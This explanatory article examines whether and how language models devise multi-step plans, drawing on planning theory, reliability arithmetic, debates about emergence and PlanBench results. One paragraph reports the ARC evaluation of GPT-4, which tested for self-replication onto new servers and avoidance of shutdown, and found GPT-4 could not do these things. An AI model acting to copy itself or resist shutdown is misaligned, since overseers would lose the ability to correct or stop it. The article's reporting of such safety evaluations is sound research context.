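# Strategic Planning in Generative AI Models: Whether and How Models Devise Multi-Step Strategies for the Goals They Are Given

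## What it means for a model to plan toward a goal it is given

Large language models produce text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Developers train them mainly to predict text, but people also give them goals that take many steps to reach, such as repairing software or booking a trip, and the models often succeed. Researchers disagree about how. A model might work out a route to the goal, recall one from the text it was trained on, or succeed largely because of the software around it. The goals discussed here are ones that a developer or user has assigned to the model. Most of the vocabulary for discussing these goals comes from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that dates from the early 1970s.

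### A truck and a parcel

Suppose a parcel is in York and has to get to Leeds, and the only truck is in Leeds. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here is where the truck and the parcel are. An *action* turns one state into another. The four actions here are driving to York, driving to Leeds, loading, and unloading. Each action has preconditions (loading works only when the truck and parcel are in the same city) and effects (after loading, the parcel is in the truck). The *goal* is a condition on the final state. In this example, the parcel must be in Leeds and out of the truck, but the truck can be in either city.

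A *plan* is an ordered set of actions meant to lead from the present state to the goal. In this example, the plan is to drive to York, load the parcel, drive to Leeds and unload it. *DUPLEX* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, gives the usual test of whether a plan works. Each action's preconditions must hold just before it is taken, and the final state must satisfy the goal. The test is easy to apply, but finding a plan that passes it can be very hard. Four actions allow 256 sequences of four steps, and exactly one of them delivers the parcel. At twenty steps there are more than a trillion sequences. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) states that the number of candidate plans grows exponentially with their length. Any planner therefore needs a way to ignore nearly all of them.

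Textbook planning also simplifies the world. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) lists the standard assumptions of planning problems written in PDDL (a formal language for describing them): nothing changes except through the planner's own actions, every action has a predictable result, and the planner can see everything relevant. In practice, roads close and other drivers collect parcels. A *strategy* is a plan that also covers what to do as conditions change or others act, for instance by naming a second road in case the first is closed.

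A *sub-goal* is an intermediate state worth reaching because it helps with the assigned goal, such as "truck in York" or "parcel in truck". Driving to York takes the truck away from the parcel's destination, so a rule of always heading for the destination would fail at once. The right first move depends on a later one, and working out later steps before choosing the present one is called *look-ahead*. An *instrumental* sub-goal is one that helps with many different goals, as a full tank of fuel would help with almost any delivery.

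### From predicting text to taking actions

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of a model's training, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve later predictions. The text includes itineraries, recipes, project schedules, annotated chess games and much discussion of why plans fail, although nobody sets the model delivery problems as explicit tasks. Learning the regularities that produced such text helps the model predict it well.

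Reinforcement learning comes later. The model makes attempts, these are scored, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the early 2020s the scores mostly reflected which answers people preferred, and this changed a model's manner more than its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams as 73.7% before that training and 74.0% after it. Developers have since put much more weight on attempts whose outcome a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Unlike training on preferences, this gives no reward to a plan that reads well but fails.

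Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. The model can use this text as a scratch pad because it reads back everything it has written so far. In the parcel example, a model can write that the truck is in Leeds and the parcel is not, then use those statements to conclude that the truck must go to York first. Researchers can also inspect written reasoning, although a model may do part of its planning internally.

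A model on its own only returns text and cannot carry out actions. An *agent* is a model run in a loop in which the model proposes an action, a tool carries it out, and the result comes back as text that the model uses to propose the next action. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice at each step as depending on the goal and on all the observations, actions and any written reasoning so far. The *scaffold* is the software that runs the loop and supplies tools, memory and instructions. A good scaffold can make a weak planner look strong, for example by keeping a list of unfinished sub-goals, so it is not always obvious whether an ability belongs to the model or to the model and scaffold together.

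### Writing a plan, carrying it out and repairing it

Four abilities often go under the single name of planning, and a model can have some of them without the rest.

The least demanding kind of planning is writing a *plausible* plan, one that reads like the plans people write. "Collect the parcel, drive it to Leeds, hand it over" is plausible, but useless to a driver who does not realise that the truck is in the wrong city. Readers cannot reliably judge whether a plan is useful. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) found that the plans users liked were not always the plans that helped them answer questions. A developer who trains a model on approval alone may therefore be teaching it to write plans that are plausible but not useful.

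Writing a *valid* plan is harder, since every action's preconditions have to hold and the final state has to satisfy the goal. A computer can check both without anyone carrying out the plan, provided its description of the world is accurate. Most formal tests of planning therefore measure validity.

A model that has a plan must still carry it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated execution from planning by giving models the plan. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it got a word and had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge remembered from training. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when they answered without written reasoning, even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had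 made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. Written reasoning helped greatly. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four additions in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model built on V3, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Failure at a long task therefore does not by itself show that a model could not plan, because it may have had the right plan and made a mistake in carrying it out.

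The remaining ability is revising or resuming a plan after something goes wrong. Duan and colleagues collected 1,259 records of agents working on websites and in office software, and marked 1,403 errors in them. In one record, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, typed the airport code there, noticed the problem a step later and soon reopened the airline's page. The agents recovered without outside help from 725 of the errors, a little over half, often within a few steps. The rate varied considerably, and the agent built on GPT-5 recovered from only 66 of 201 errors on web tasks. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did worse in *ReflectPO* (2026). It made at least one error in most of its runs and later corrected fewer than a fifth of its faulty steps.

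In most of these recoveries, the screen or the tool showed the agent what its last action had done. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, concludes that models do not reliably improve their answers when they have only their own judgement to rely on, and sometimes make them worse. In one comparison of three models that it cites, the weakest corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7%, perhaps because the strongest model's few remaining errors were the hard ones. Whatever the reason, an agent's ability to repair a plan depends on how much feedback it gets from its environment, which varies from one task to another.

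### The arithmetic of long plans

Suppose that a plan has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before, and that a single failure ruins the whole. The chance of completing the plan is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = pⁿ

| Reliability of each step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 66% | 12% | under 0.01% | about 7 steps |
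| 0.99 | 96% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

The last column is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), found by solving the formula for *n*. Sinha and colleagues use this relation to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it makes the plan a model can finish half the time about ten times longer.

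The formula leaves out error correction. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its failed steps before they do any damage, each step fails permanently with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *p* at 0.90 and half of all errors repaired, the effective reliability is 0.95, and the chance of finishing twenty steps rises from 12% to 36%. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, the chance rises to 82%, the same as if every step were 99% reliable without repair.

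Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the idea about as far as it will go. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves. A system that errs once in a hundred moves will on average fail around the hundredth. The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of the model, sampled several answers, and accepted an answer only when it was *k* votes ahead of every rival. If a right answer with probability *p* competes against a single wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

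1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At *p* = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, this leaves about one error in a hundred million moves and a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle. The system did complete it without an error, using fairly small models. This demonstrates reliable execution, since the researchers had decided beforehand what counted as a step.

The formula also wrongly assumes that *p* stays constant. Sinha and colleagues altered the record of a model's earlier turns to include more or fewer mistakes, and found that models made more mistakes when the record contained more. Larger models were no less susceptible, though models that reason in writing were largely immune. The length of a task can itself reduce accuracy too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths. When the task had twice as many steps, accuracy fell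 on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. The longer lists that the models had to read accounted for the largest share of the drop, though only about half of it on the second model. With the lists held fixed, asking for more steps made little difference to the first model but had a measurable effect on the second.

It is still unclear whether real agents follow anything like the simple formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted it to software tasks, using minutes of human working time in place of steps, and found that it did about as well as the more complicated curve then in use. Under the formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. By February 2026, new analysis had led Ord to accept, in *Hazard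 Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate of failure seems to fall as a task proceeds. Zhao's objection also applies to that reading. If some tasks are harder than others, then successes at great lengths come mostly from the easy ones, and the overall curve flattens even when the rate of failure within each task is constant. Curves of success against task length, the basis of the "time horizons" that evaluators quote for agents, cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

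### "Emergent" in three senses

The question of whether models learn to plan unasked became prominent in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the risks of what was then the company's newest model, lists a few worrying capabilities that tend to emerge as models grow more powerful, starting with the ability to "create and act on long-term plans". OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test for a similar ability. The center put GPT-4 in an early scaffold, a simple loop in which the model could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, and tested whether it could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 could not do these things effectively, but the testers could not train it further for these tasks and did not have the version that OpenAI released.

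Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller definition. A model capable of long-horizon planning can make plans of many interdependent steps, within and across many domains, and can "sensibly adapt its plans in light of unexpected obstacles or adversaries". Its planning also carries over to new settings and does not rely heavily on trial and error. This excludes a model that has only memorised delivery routes, as well as one that relies mainly on driving around until it finds the right address. The definition sets no thresholds, so two researchers can accept it and still disagree about whether a given model meets it. It also doesn't specify whose goal the plan serves. Shevlane and colleagues treat a model's pursuit of goals other than those its developer or user supplied as a question of propensity, separate from capability.

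The word "emerge" is harder to use clearly than "plan" because it has three meanings. It may mean that training did not target an ability, that smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it, or that the ability appears suddenly at some size. An ability that appears suddenly is also absent in smaller models, but whether training targeted it is a separate matter. For example, an untargeted ability can grow slowly, and developers can deliberately train for an ability that still appears suddenly. "Emerge" on its own is best kept for abilities that training did not target, with the other meanings spelled out where intended.

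*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Most of the paper's examples also appeared suddenly as models grew. On a test of simple arithmetic such as three-digit addition, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and then accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Prompting a model to reason in writing was no better than asking for the answer directly until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters. The paper also touches on emergence in the sense of abilities that developers did not target, noting that such tasks were not explicitly included in pretraining.

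Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, using the same arithmetic as the table above, with tokens in place of steps. When a five-digit answer is scored as right or wrong, all five digits must be correct. If the probability of getting each digit right rises smoothly with model size, the probability of getting all five right is its fifth power, which stays near zero for a long while and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family by rescoring the same answers by the number of wrong digits, and the jump became a steady slope. When they gave the small models many more problems, those models also scored above chance; the earlier tests had included too few problems for them to get one right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence had appeared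 under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

Wei and colleagues had warned in their own paper that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual improvement, though they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation. Some later evidence supports their doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through pretraining and scored them with continuous measures, including one that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. Performance still stayed flat until the models' prediction error fell below a certain level, then began to climb. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the runs fell into distinct clusters of better and worse models, even on a continuous measure. Scoring rules therefore probably explain most, but not all, of the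 famous jumps.

For planning, the all-or-nothing score is also hard to dismiss as a mere artefact, because a plan to send a parcel to Leeds fails if the parcel doesn't arrive. When the reliability of single steps rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the share of twenty-step plans that succeed rises from 12% to 82%, which matters to anyone relying on those plans. This jump can occur without any abrupt change inside the model. A sudden gain in completed plans is therefore poor evidence about where the ability came from, which is what the untargeted sense of "emergent" concerns. That sense has become harder to apply since 2023, because developers now reward models directly for finishing tasks of many steps.

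## Four views of where the ability comes from

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes a dispute over whether language models can plan. One side holds that a model producing text token by token cannot search and backtrack as planning requires. The other points to the results of reasoning models in competitive programming, mathematics and games of strategy. People who accept those results still disagree about their source, and their views can be divided into four. On the retrieval view, models adapt plans recalled from training text. On the prediction view, they learn to plan by learning to predict text. On the reward view, they learn to plan mainly through reinforcement learning. On the system view, planning belongs to the model together with its written reasoning, tools and scaffold.

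### Plans as adapted recall

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, leads the group most closely identified with the retrieval view. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that a model passes its input through the same fixed set of layers for every token, so a hard question gets no more time per token than an easy one. The search for a plan, by contrast, can grow enormously with the size of the problem. They give an example from first-order logic, where no procedure can decide in every case whether a theorem follows from premises, because some searches for a proof never end. Yet a model asked for a yes or no answers as quickly as it would answer an easy question. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that it cannot be reaching such answers by principled reasoning.

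One objection to the bounded-computation argument is that a model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this and answered that step-by-step prompting or training changes the original task. That answer concedes much of the objection, because a model that does *C* units of computation per token and writes *T* tokens does *C* × *T* in all, and *T* can grow with the difficulty of the problem. The model still cannot try every possible plan. Even at one token per candidate, 100,000 tokens would cover all the eight-step sequences in the parcel example (65,536) but not the nine-step ones (262,144). Conventional planning programs cannot try every plan either. The argument therefore rules out open-ended search in an immediate answer, but it leaves open whether a model that writes at length can search selectively.

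Kambhampati attributes models' correct plans to "approximate retrieval" rather than search. In Communications of the ACM, he compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates asked may have had to reason about it, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. To test this explanation, Kambhampati's group disguised the names of actions and objects in planning problems while leaving the logic unchanged, and models of the GPT-4 generation failed almost completely.

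Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguish knowing about planning from being able to plan. A model can list what a wedding needs because many people have written such lists. An executable plan must also handle conflicts between sub-goals, as when the deposit on the hall uses up the money for the band. They argue that many reported successes come from tasks where such conflicts can be ignored, or from people who keep prompting until the plan looks right and so do the hard part of the planning themselves.

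They also don't expect a model to fix its plans by checking them. Checking a plan is usually easier than finding one, but that helps only a system that computes the answer. If a model retrieves its criticisms as well as its plans, its success at fixing a plan depends on whether the training text contained similar corrections.

Their remedy, LLM-Modulo, has the model propose a plan and other software, called critics, check it. "Hard" critics test correctness, including timing and resource use. One is VAL, which checks plans written in PDDL. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and a language model may serve as one. A controller combines the objections into the next prompt, which may be a simple "try again", a full list of faults, or a suggested repair. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan. People help describe the domain once and complete the specification of each problem,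 but they take no part in the loop.

Any plan this arrangement returns is correct, provided that the critics' description of the world is accurate. But it may return no plan, since the model must first propose one that passes. With VAL as critic and up to 15 rounds, the success rate reached 82% on a block-stacking problem and 70% on a delivery problem, but only about 10% when the researchers disguised the block-stacking problem's vocabulary. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) favour using models to write a solver for a whole family of problems rather than individual plans. People can verify the solver once, then run it with little or no further use of the model.

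Kambhampati's group has changed its position in one important respect. In 2024 it reported that prompting models to reason step by step did little for their planning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, treat it as beyond dispute that text produced before an answer improves performance. They now dispute the explanation. In their account, outcome-scored training takes the checker's half of the LLM-Modulo loop and compiles its verdicts into the model. The text before the answer need not describe any reasoning. It may simply be an addition *A* to the task *T* that makes a correct answer more likely:

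P(solves *T* | *T* + *A*) > P(solves *T* | *T*)

They cite their own finding that models trained on the wrong mazes' search records still found paths well.

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that reasoning models fall between pattern matching and reasoning and are closer to pattern matching. He accepts that they work, but doubts that they usually learn the general procedure for a kind of problem rather than combining steps that resemble those they have seen. This version of the view is more plausible than the 2024 one, but harder to test. If combining familiar steps can produce a correct plan for a problem unlike anything in the training data, it differs from planning mainly in how reliably it works on the next problem.

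### Strategies that nobody has written down

*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026, *Strategy Science*) extends the sceptical case to business strategy. McBride argues that models favour whatever their training text contains most often. Pretraining gives common patterns the highest probabilities, and the usual ways of choosing each next token discard the least likely candidates, so models seldom produce rare ideas. "Mean" in the title refers loosely to what is typical of human writing on a subject.

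McBride arranges strategic tasks by their distance from that centre. Models do well at gathering documents, combining opinions and applying standard frameworks to a firm's competitive position. They can also handle analogies and simple strategies made from familiar parts, such as a loyalty scheme for a company selling home fitness equipment. Causal reasoning is harder for them, because a price cut, for example, may provoke rivals and strain operations as well as raise demand. Long-range planning is harder still, because a firm must keep a causal model of its advantage intact for years while competitors respond, and small flaws compound. The hardest task is producing a new idea that contradicts several accepted beliefs at once.

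McBride's example is the 2007 iPhone, which had no keyboard, a sealed battery, a glass screen, a nearly full desktop operating system and no 3G. Each of these choices went against the industry's consensus. McBride argues that a model trained on the text of 2006 and asked for an innovative phone would have proposed a better BlackBerry. Telling it to reject the consensus would not have helped, because nobody could have told it which beliefs to reject.

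This argument has a gap, because a sequence can be new even if each of its tokens is likely, just as a new delivery route can consist entirely of ordinary roads. McBride accepts that models recombine familiar parts, but doesn't clearly say when recombination stops producing important novelty. A model could also find out which beliefs to reject by trying thousands of combinations and testing the results. That works in mathematics, where a wrong idea can be ruled out quickly and easily. In May 2026, two months after McBride's article appeared, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question. This is hard to reconcile with McBride's claim that current architectures will never make scientific breakthroughs. The claim about strategy is better supported, since a firm can launch only a few phones, but more because strategies are expensive to test than because of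 how often ideas appear in text. McBride's figures on planning also come from models of 2025 and earlier.

### Predicting people who plan

Much of the text that models train on was written by people pursuing goals. On the prediction view, a model that learns to predict such text well must learn something about those goals and the steps that serve them. The probability of the next piece of text can be written as a sum over the goals *g* that the people described might have:

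P(next | text) = Σ P(*g* | text) × P(next | *g*, text)

The first factor is a guess about the goal, and the second is a guess about what someone with that goal would do next. A predictor doesn't have to calculate the sum explicitly, but its predictions get better when either guess does.

In a dispatcher's log of the parcel example, before anything has moved, a predictor that uses only the fact that the four possible actions are equally common gives each a probability of one quarter. Training penalises a predictor by log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually came next, so the penalty here is two bits. A predictor that computes that the truck must go to York first might give that action a probability of 0.9, which reduces the penalty to 0.15 bits. Over an enormous quantity of text, such reductions push the model towards whatever internal process produces them.

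According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that trained the model explains what models can do in terms of compression. On this view, a model that predicts unseen data well has found the structure behind it, and small improvements in prediction can bring large changes in what the model can do. The team links this to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours the shortest programs able to reproduce the data. A short program that reproduced a million delivery logs would presumably include the rules that deliveries follow.

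*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) shows that prediction can yield such rules, at least on a small scale. The researchers trained small models only to predict sequences of actions in textbook planning domains, then extracted an explicit description of each action's preconditions and effects. In the block-stacking domain, planning with descriptions extracted from short sequences was perfectly accurate. However, the training data consisted entirely of actions. Knowing what each action does is also only part of planning, though a large part, and the extracted rules still needed a procedure to search through them.

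One weakness of the prediction view is that people leave much of their planning out of what they write. A log records the drive to York but not the routes that the dispatcher considered and rejected. A model could predict most such text from local cues, so being unable to look twenty steps ahead would hurt its predictions little. It also learns to predict bad plans as faithfully as good ones. Defenders of the view can reply that step-by-step prompts improved models' answers before reasoning models existed, which suggests that pretraining had already given models some ability that the prompts brought out. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, models at the start of 2025 used strategies such as working backwards only when prompted, whereas most new ones now do so without prompting. Reinforcement learning is the usual explanation for that change.

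### Rewarding plans that work

On the reward view, a model learns fragments of plans in pretraining, and reinforcement learning on scored outcomes teaches it to assemble them. Scoring outcomes favors plans that work, whereas training on prediction alone doesn't favor them over plans that people would commonly write. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, DeepSeek trained R1 by rewarding correct final answers, without checking whether the reasoning in between was sound.

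The fragments matter because they give training something to reinforce. If a pretrained model finds a valid plan for a problem once in a hundred attempts, it has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance is under 0.01%, and training has almost nothing to reinforce. This view explains how planning might improve greatly after pretraining without arising from nothing. It also explains why developers would begin with problems that a model can sometimes solve and move on to harder ones.

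Reinforcement learning may also supply the training on corrections that Kambhampati's group found missing in 2024. A model's own attempts include mistakes and sometimes recoveries. When an attempt that recovers from a mistake earns a reward, the model becomes more likely to notice and repair similar mistakes. Published text contains relatively few such recoveries because authors usually remove their false starts.

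People at OpenAI now describe progress largely in these terms. Yann Dubois says progress suddenly feels faster partly because of greater reliability and the spread of reinforcement learning into real-world work (thetranscriptdesk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*). Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and dismissed some earlier negative results as products of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. However, OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the reasoning behind its unit distance proof, so outsiders cannot check this description against the original text.

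Supporters of the reward view disagree about how much of the ability the reward creates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes R1's training as *eliciting* long reasoning, which suggests that the ability was already there. If it was, the reward view differs from the prediction view only in emphasis. The survey also notes that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned from selected examples of worked reasoning, and that only a later version added outcome-based reinforcement learning. A model can therefore pick up the habit of reasoning at length by imitation. The stronger form of the reward view is that outcome scoring produces combinations of steps that neither pretraining nor imitation would make likely.

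Kambhampati's group objects that R1's training method spreads the final reward evenly over every token of an attempt, and so never identifies the step that mattered. They consider the result close to ordinary imitation of the model's own successes, with an added incentive to write more. But a useful step will appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over many attempts even an evenly spread reward reinforces it, though inefficiently. This does not show that the model learns to plan. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained in this way on noughts and crosses that wrote out a correct conditional plan while misdescribing the board. The researchers took this as a sign of learned cues rather than real internal search.

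### Planning with notes and tools

On the system view, the question is whether the whole agent plans, not whether the bare model does. A haulage firm has a delivery plan even if it is on a wall chart that nobody in the office could recite. An agent may likewise keep its plan in written reasoning, a file of notes and a list of unfinished sub-goals, and consult each when it needs to. *TRACE* (2026), in a section entitled "Why Reasoning Is Not in the Language Model", attributes the main advances of the past five years to methods that get models to do more computation. These include having models write intermediate steps, vote among several lines of reasoning, search over branching ones, and alternate reasoning with action, all of which add something to a single pass through the model.

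This view directly answers the bounded-computation argument. Limits on what a model can do per token are weak evidence about the limits of a system that can write any amount of text, store results outside the model and run a search program when needed. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* makes a related argument against sceptics, that some hard problems may never be solved in a single stretch of written reasoning, but a model could learn to solve them by running code or by making several passes with a memory. It also argues that failures on individual problems cannot prove that an ability is absent.

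The dispute intensified in 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' performance collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, replied that features of the experiment had confounded that conclusion. They attributed the collapse to an "agentic gap", meaning limits on what the models had to work with. On this account, a test that forbids tools artificially handicaps the model.

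Kambhampati agrees with part of this. He told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software often guides the model and verifies its output, and LLM-Modulo is a design for such a system. But he does not conclude from this that the model plans. Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguish a model's private reasoning from its calls to tools. The model can freely revise its private text, which need not mean anything to anyone else. A tool call has to be in a form the tool can use, and it may have effects that nobody can reverse, such as the time lost when an agent sends a truck to the wrong city.

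Taken too far, the system view makes success uninformative about what each part contributed. If an agent passes a delivery problem to a conventional planning program, the combined system plans well, but the model has only translated the problem. Comparisons can separate the contributions. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gives models 1,040 planning questions under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning in writing first, and working as an agent that can read and write files. Comparing one model across conditions shows how much writing and file access add, while comparing models within a condition shows how much a better model adds. The system view is most useful when it leads to experiments like this, because they turn the question of where an ability lies into one of what happens when one part changes.

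### What each view predicts

The views can overlap. Someone might think that prediction supplies knowledge of actions, that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine them, and that notes make long plans manageable. The views differ more in their implications for what happens when the problem, the training or the surrounding software changes. Few proponents have taken a position on every point below, so many of the entries are inferences from their arguments.

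| Point in dispute | Retrieval view | Prediction view | Reward view | System view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzles | Sharp drop when a puzzle is disguised or unlike the training text | Success where text has taught the underlying rules | Success mainly on puzzles resembling those used in scored training | Success depends on being able to record and check each state |
| Long tasks | Failure once steps interfere, unless an outside checker steps in | Gradual improvement as prediction improves | Large improvement when training includes long tasks | Notes and tools extend tasks with no change to the model |
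| Opponents | Stock responses that fail against unusual play | Good anticipation of typical human behaviour | Strong play where training included opponents | Stronger play with a simulator or search tool |
| Sub-goals | Familiar ones, with conflicts between them often missed | Those that people in the text pursue for similar goals | Whatever raises the score, including some that nobody wrote down | Those that the notes or scaffold keep in view |
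| Plans formed before writing | Little beyond associations with familiar text | Common, because later text helps to predict earlier text | Present where they raised the score | Of minor importance, since most of the plan is outside the model |
| Effect of scale | More to recall, but the same weakness on disguised problems | Steady growth in planning ability | Better fragments for later training to assemble | Helpful, though a better scaffold can partly substitute |
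| Effect of reinforcement learning | Stores a checker's verdicts, with gains close to the training problems | Brings out an ability that is already present | Creates effective new combinations of steps | Teaches better use of notes and tools |

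## Do models work plans out or recall them?

If a model relies on familiar words to recall a plan, it should do much worse when a familiar puzzle appears in unfamiliar words, whereas a model that works plans out should manage with any words that are defined. Researchers usually test this on puzzles written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, because renaming everything in such a puzzle leaves its solutions unchanged.

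### One puzzle under two sets of names

A PDDL puzzle comes in two files. The domain file lists the actions and the kinds of fact that can hold, called predicates. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the facts that the goal requires. In the parcel example, the objects are the parcel, the truck, York and Leeds. The starting facts are `(at parcel york)` and `(at truck leeds)`, and the goal is `(at parcel leeds)`. Loading looks like this:

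```
(:action load
  :parameters (?x ?y ?z)
  :precondition (and (at ?x ?z) (at ?y ?z))
  :effect (and (in ?x ?y) (not (at ?x ?z))))
```

The question marks are slots for objects. If x and y are both at z, the action is allowed, and afterwards x is in y and no longer at z. A full version would add that only parcels go into trucks. Any fact that an action doesn't mention stays as it was.

A validator such as VAL checks a plan by keeping a list of the facts that are currently true and updating it after each action. A plan that begins with `(load parcel truck york)` fails at the first action because `(at truck york)` is not on the list. A plan to drive to York and load the parcel, with no further actions, meets every precondition but does not reach the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) sorts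 failed plans into these two types and adds a third for output that a program cannot read as a plan.

Here is the loading action again, with random strings for names:

```
(:action k7w2
  :parameters (?x ?y ?z)
  :precondition (and (q9r4 ?x ?z) (q9r4 ?y ?z))
  :effect (and (m3zt ?x ?y) (not (q9r4 ?x ?z))))
```

A conventional planning program treats this as the same action. Drew McDermott used disguised domains in the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs worked for any domain. A language model, however, has been trained on many sentences in which people load things into trucks and none about k7w2. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the disguise as a way to separate reasoning about structure from pattern-matching.

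That is a little too strong, because random strings are hard to read and copy accurately, and most people would probably make more mistakes with them too. A model's failure on a disguised puzzle is therefore ambiguous. Success is more informative, because the model cannot have relied on familiar wording to find the plan, although it might still have recognised the puzzle's underlying structure.

### From GPT-4 to the first reasoning model

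Kambhampati's group built *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, and has tested new models on it since. Its best-known part is Blocksworld, in which a hand that holds one block at a time has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of two to 16 steps.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block-stacking problems, about 35%. Of 50 people who each received one of the problems, 39 solved it. The researchers then replaced the terms for actions and conditions with misleading English words, so that picking up a block became "attack" and an empty hand became "harmony". GPT-4 solved one of the 600 reworded problems. When the replacements were random strings, it solved none. Adding a worked example to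 the prompt raised the scores only to 26 with misleading words and 12 with random strings. Across all the domains tested, about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid. Kambhampati and colleagues took this as a sign of approximate retrieval.

Another result from 2023 supports that reading better than the failures alone do. The researchers gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a conventional program that repairs faulty plans. On ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. GPT-4's plans were often wrong, but close enough to a correct plan to shorten the search. When the problems used misleading names, LPG needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's plans, so the advantage over an empty plan disappeared. GPT-4 seems to have had a fair idea of what block-stacking plans look like but little ability to build one from definitions.

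OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering, did far better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported these scores within about a week of its release:

| 600 Blocksworld problems, no worked example | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 35% | 97.8% |
| Misleading words | 0.2% | 52.8% |
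| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% |

A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found a similar gap on 200 problems from another domain, where 94% were solved with ordinary names and 52% with disguised names. The group had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an approximate reasoner.

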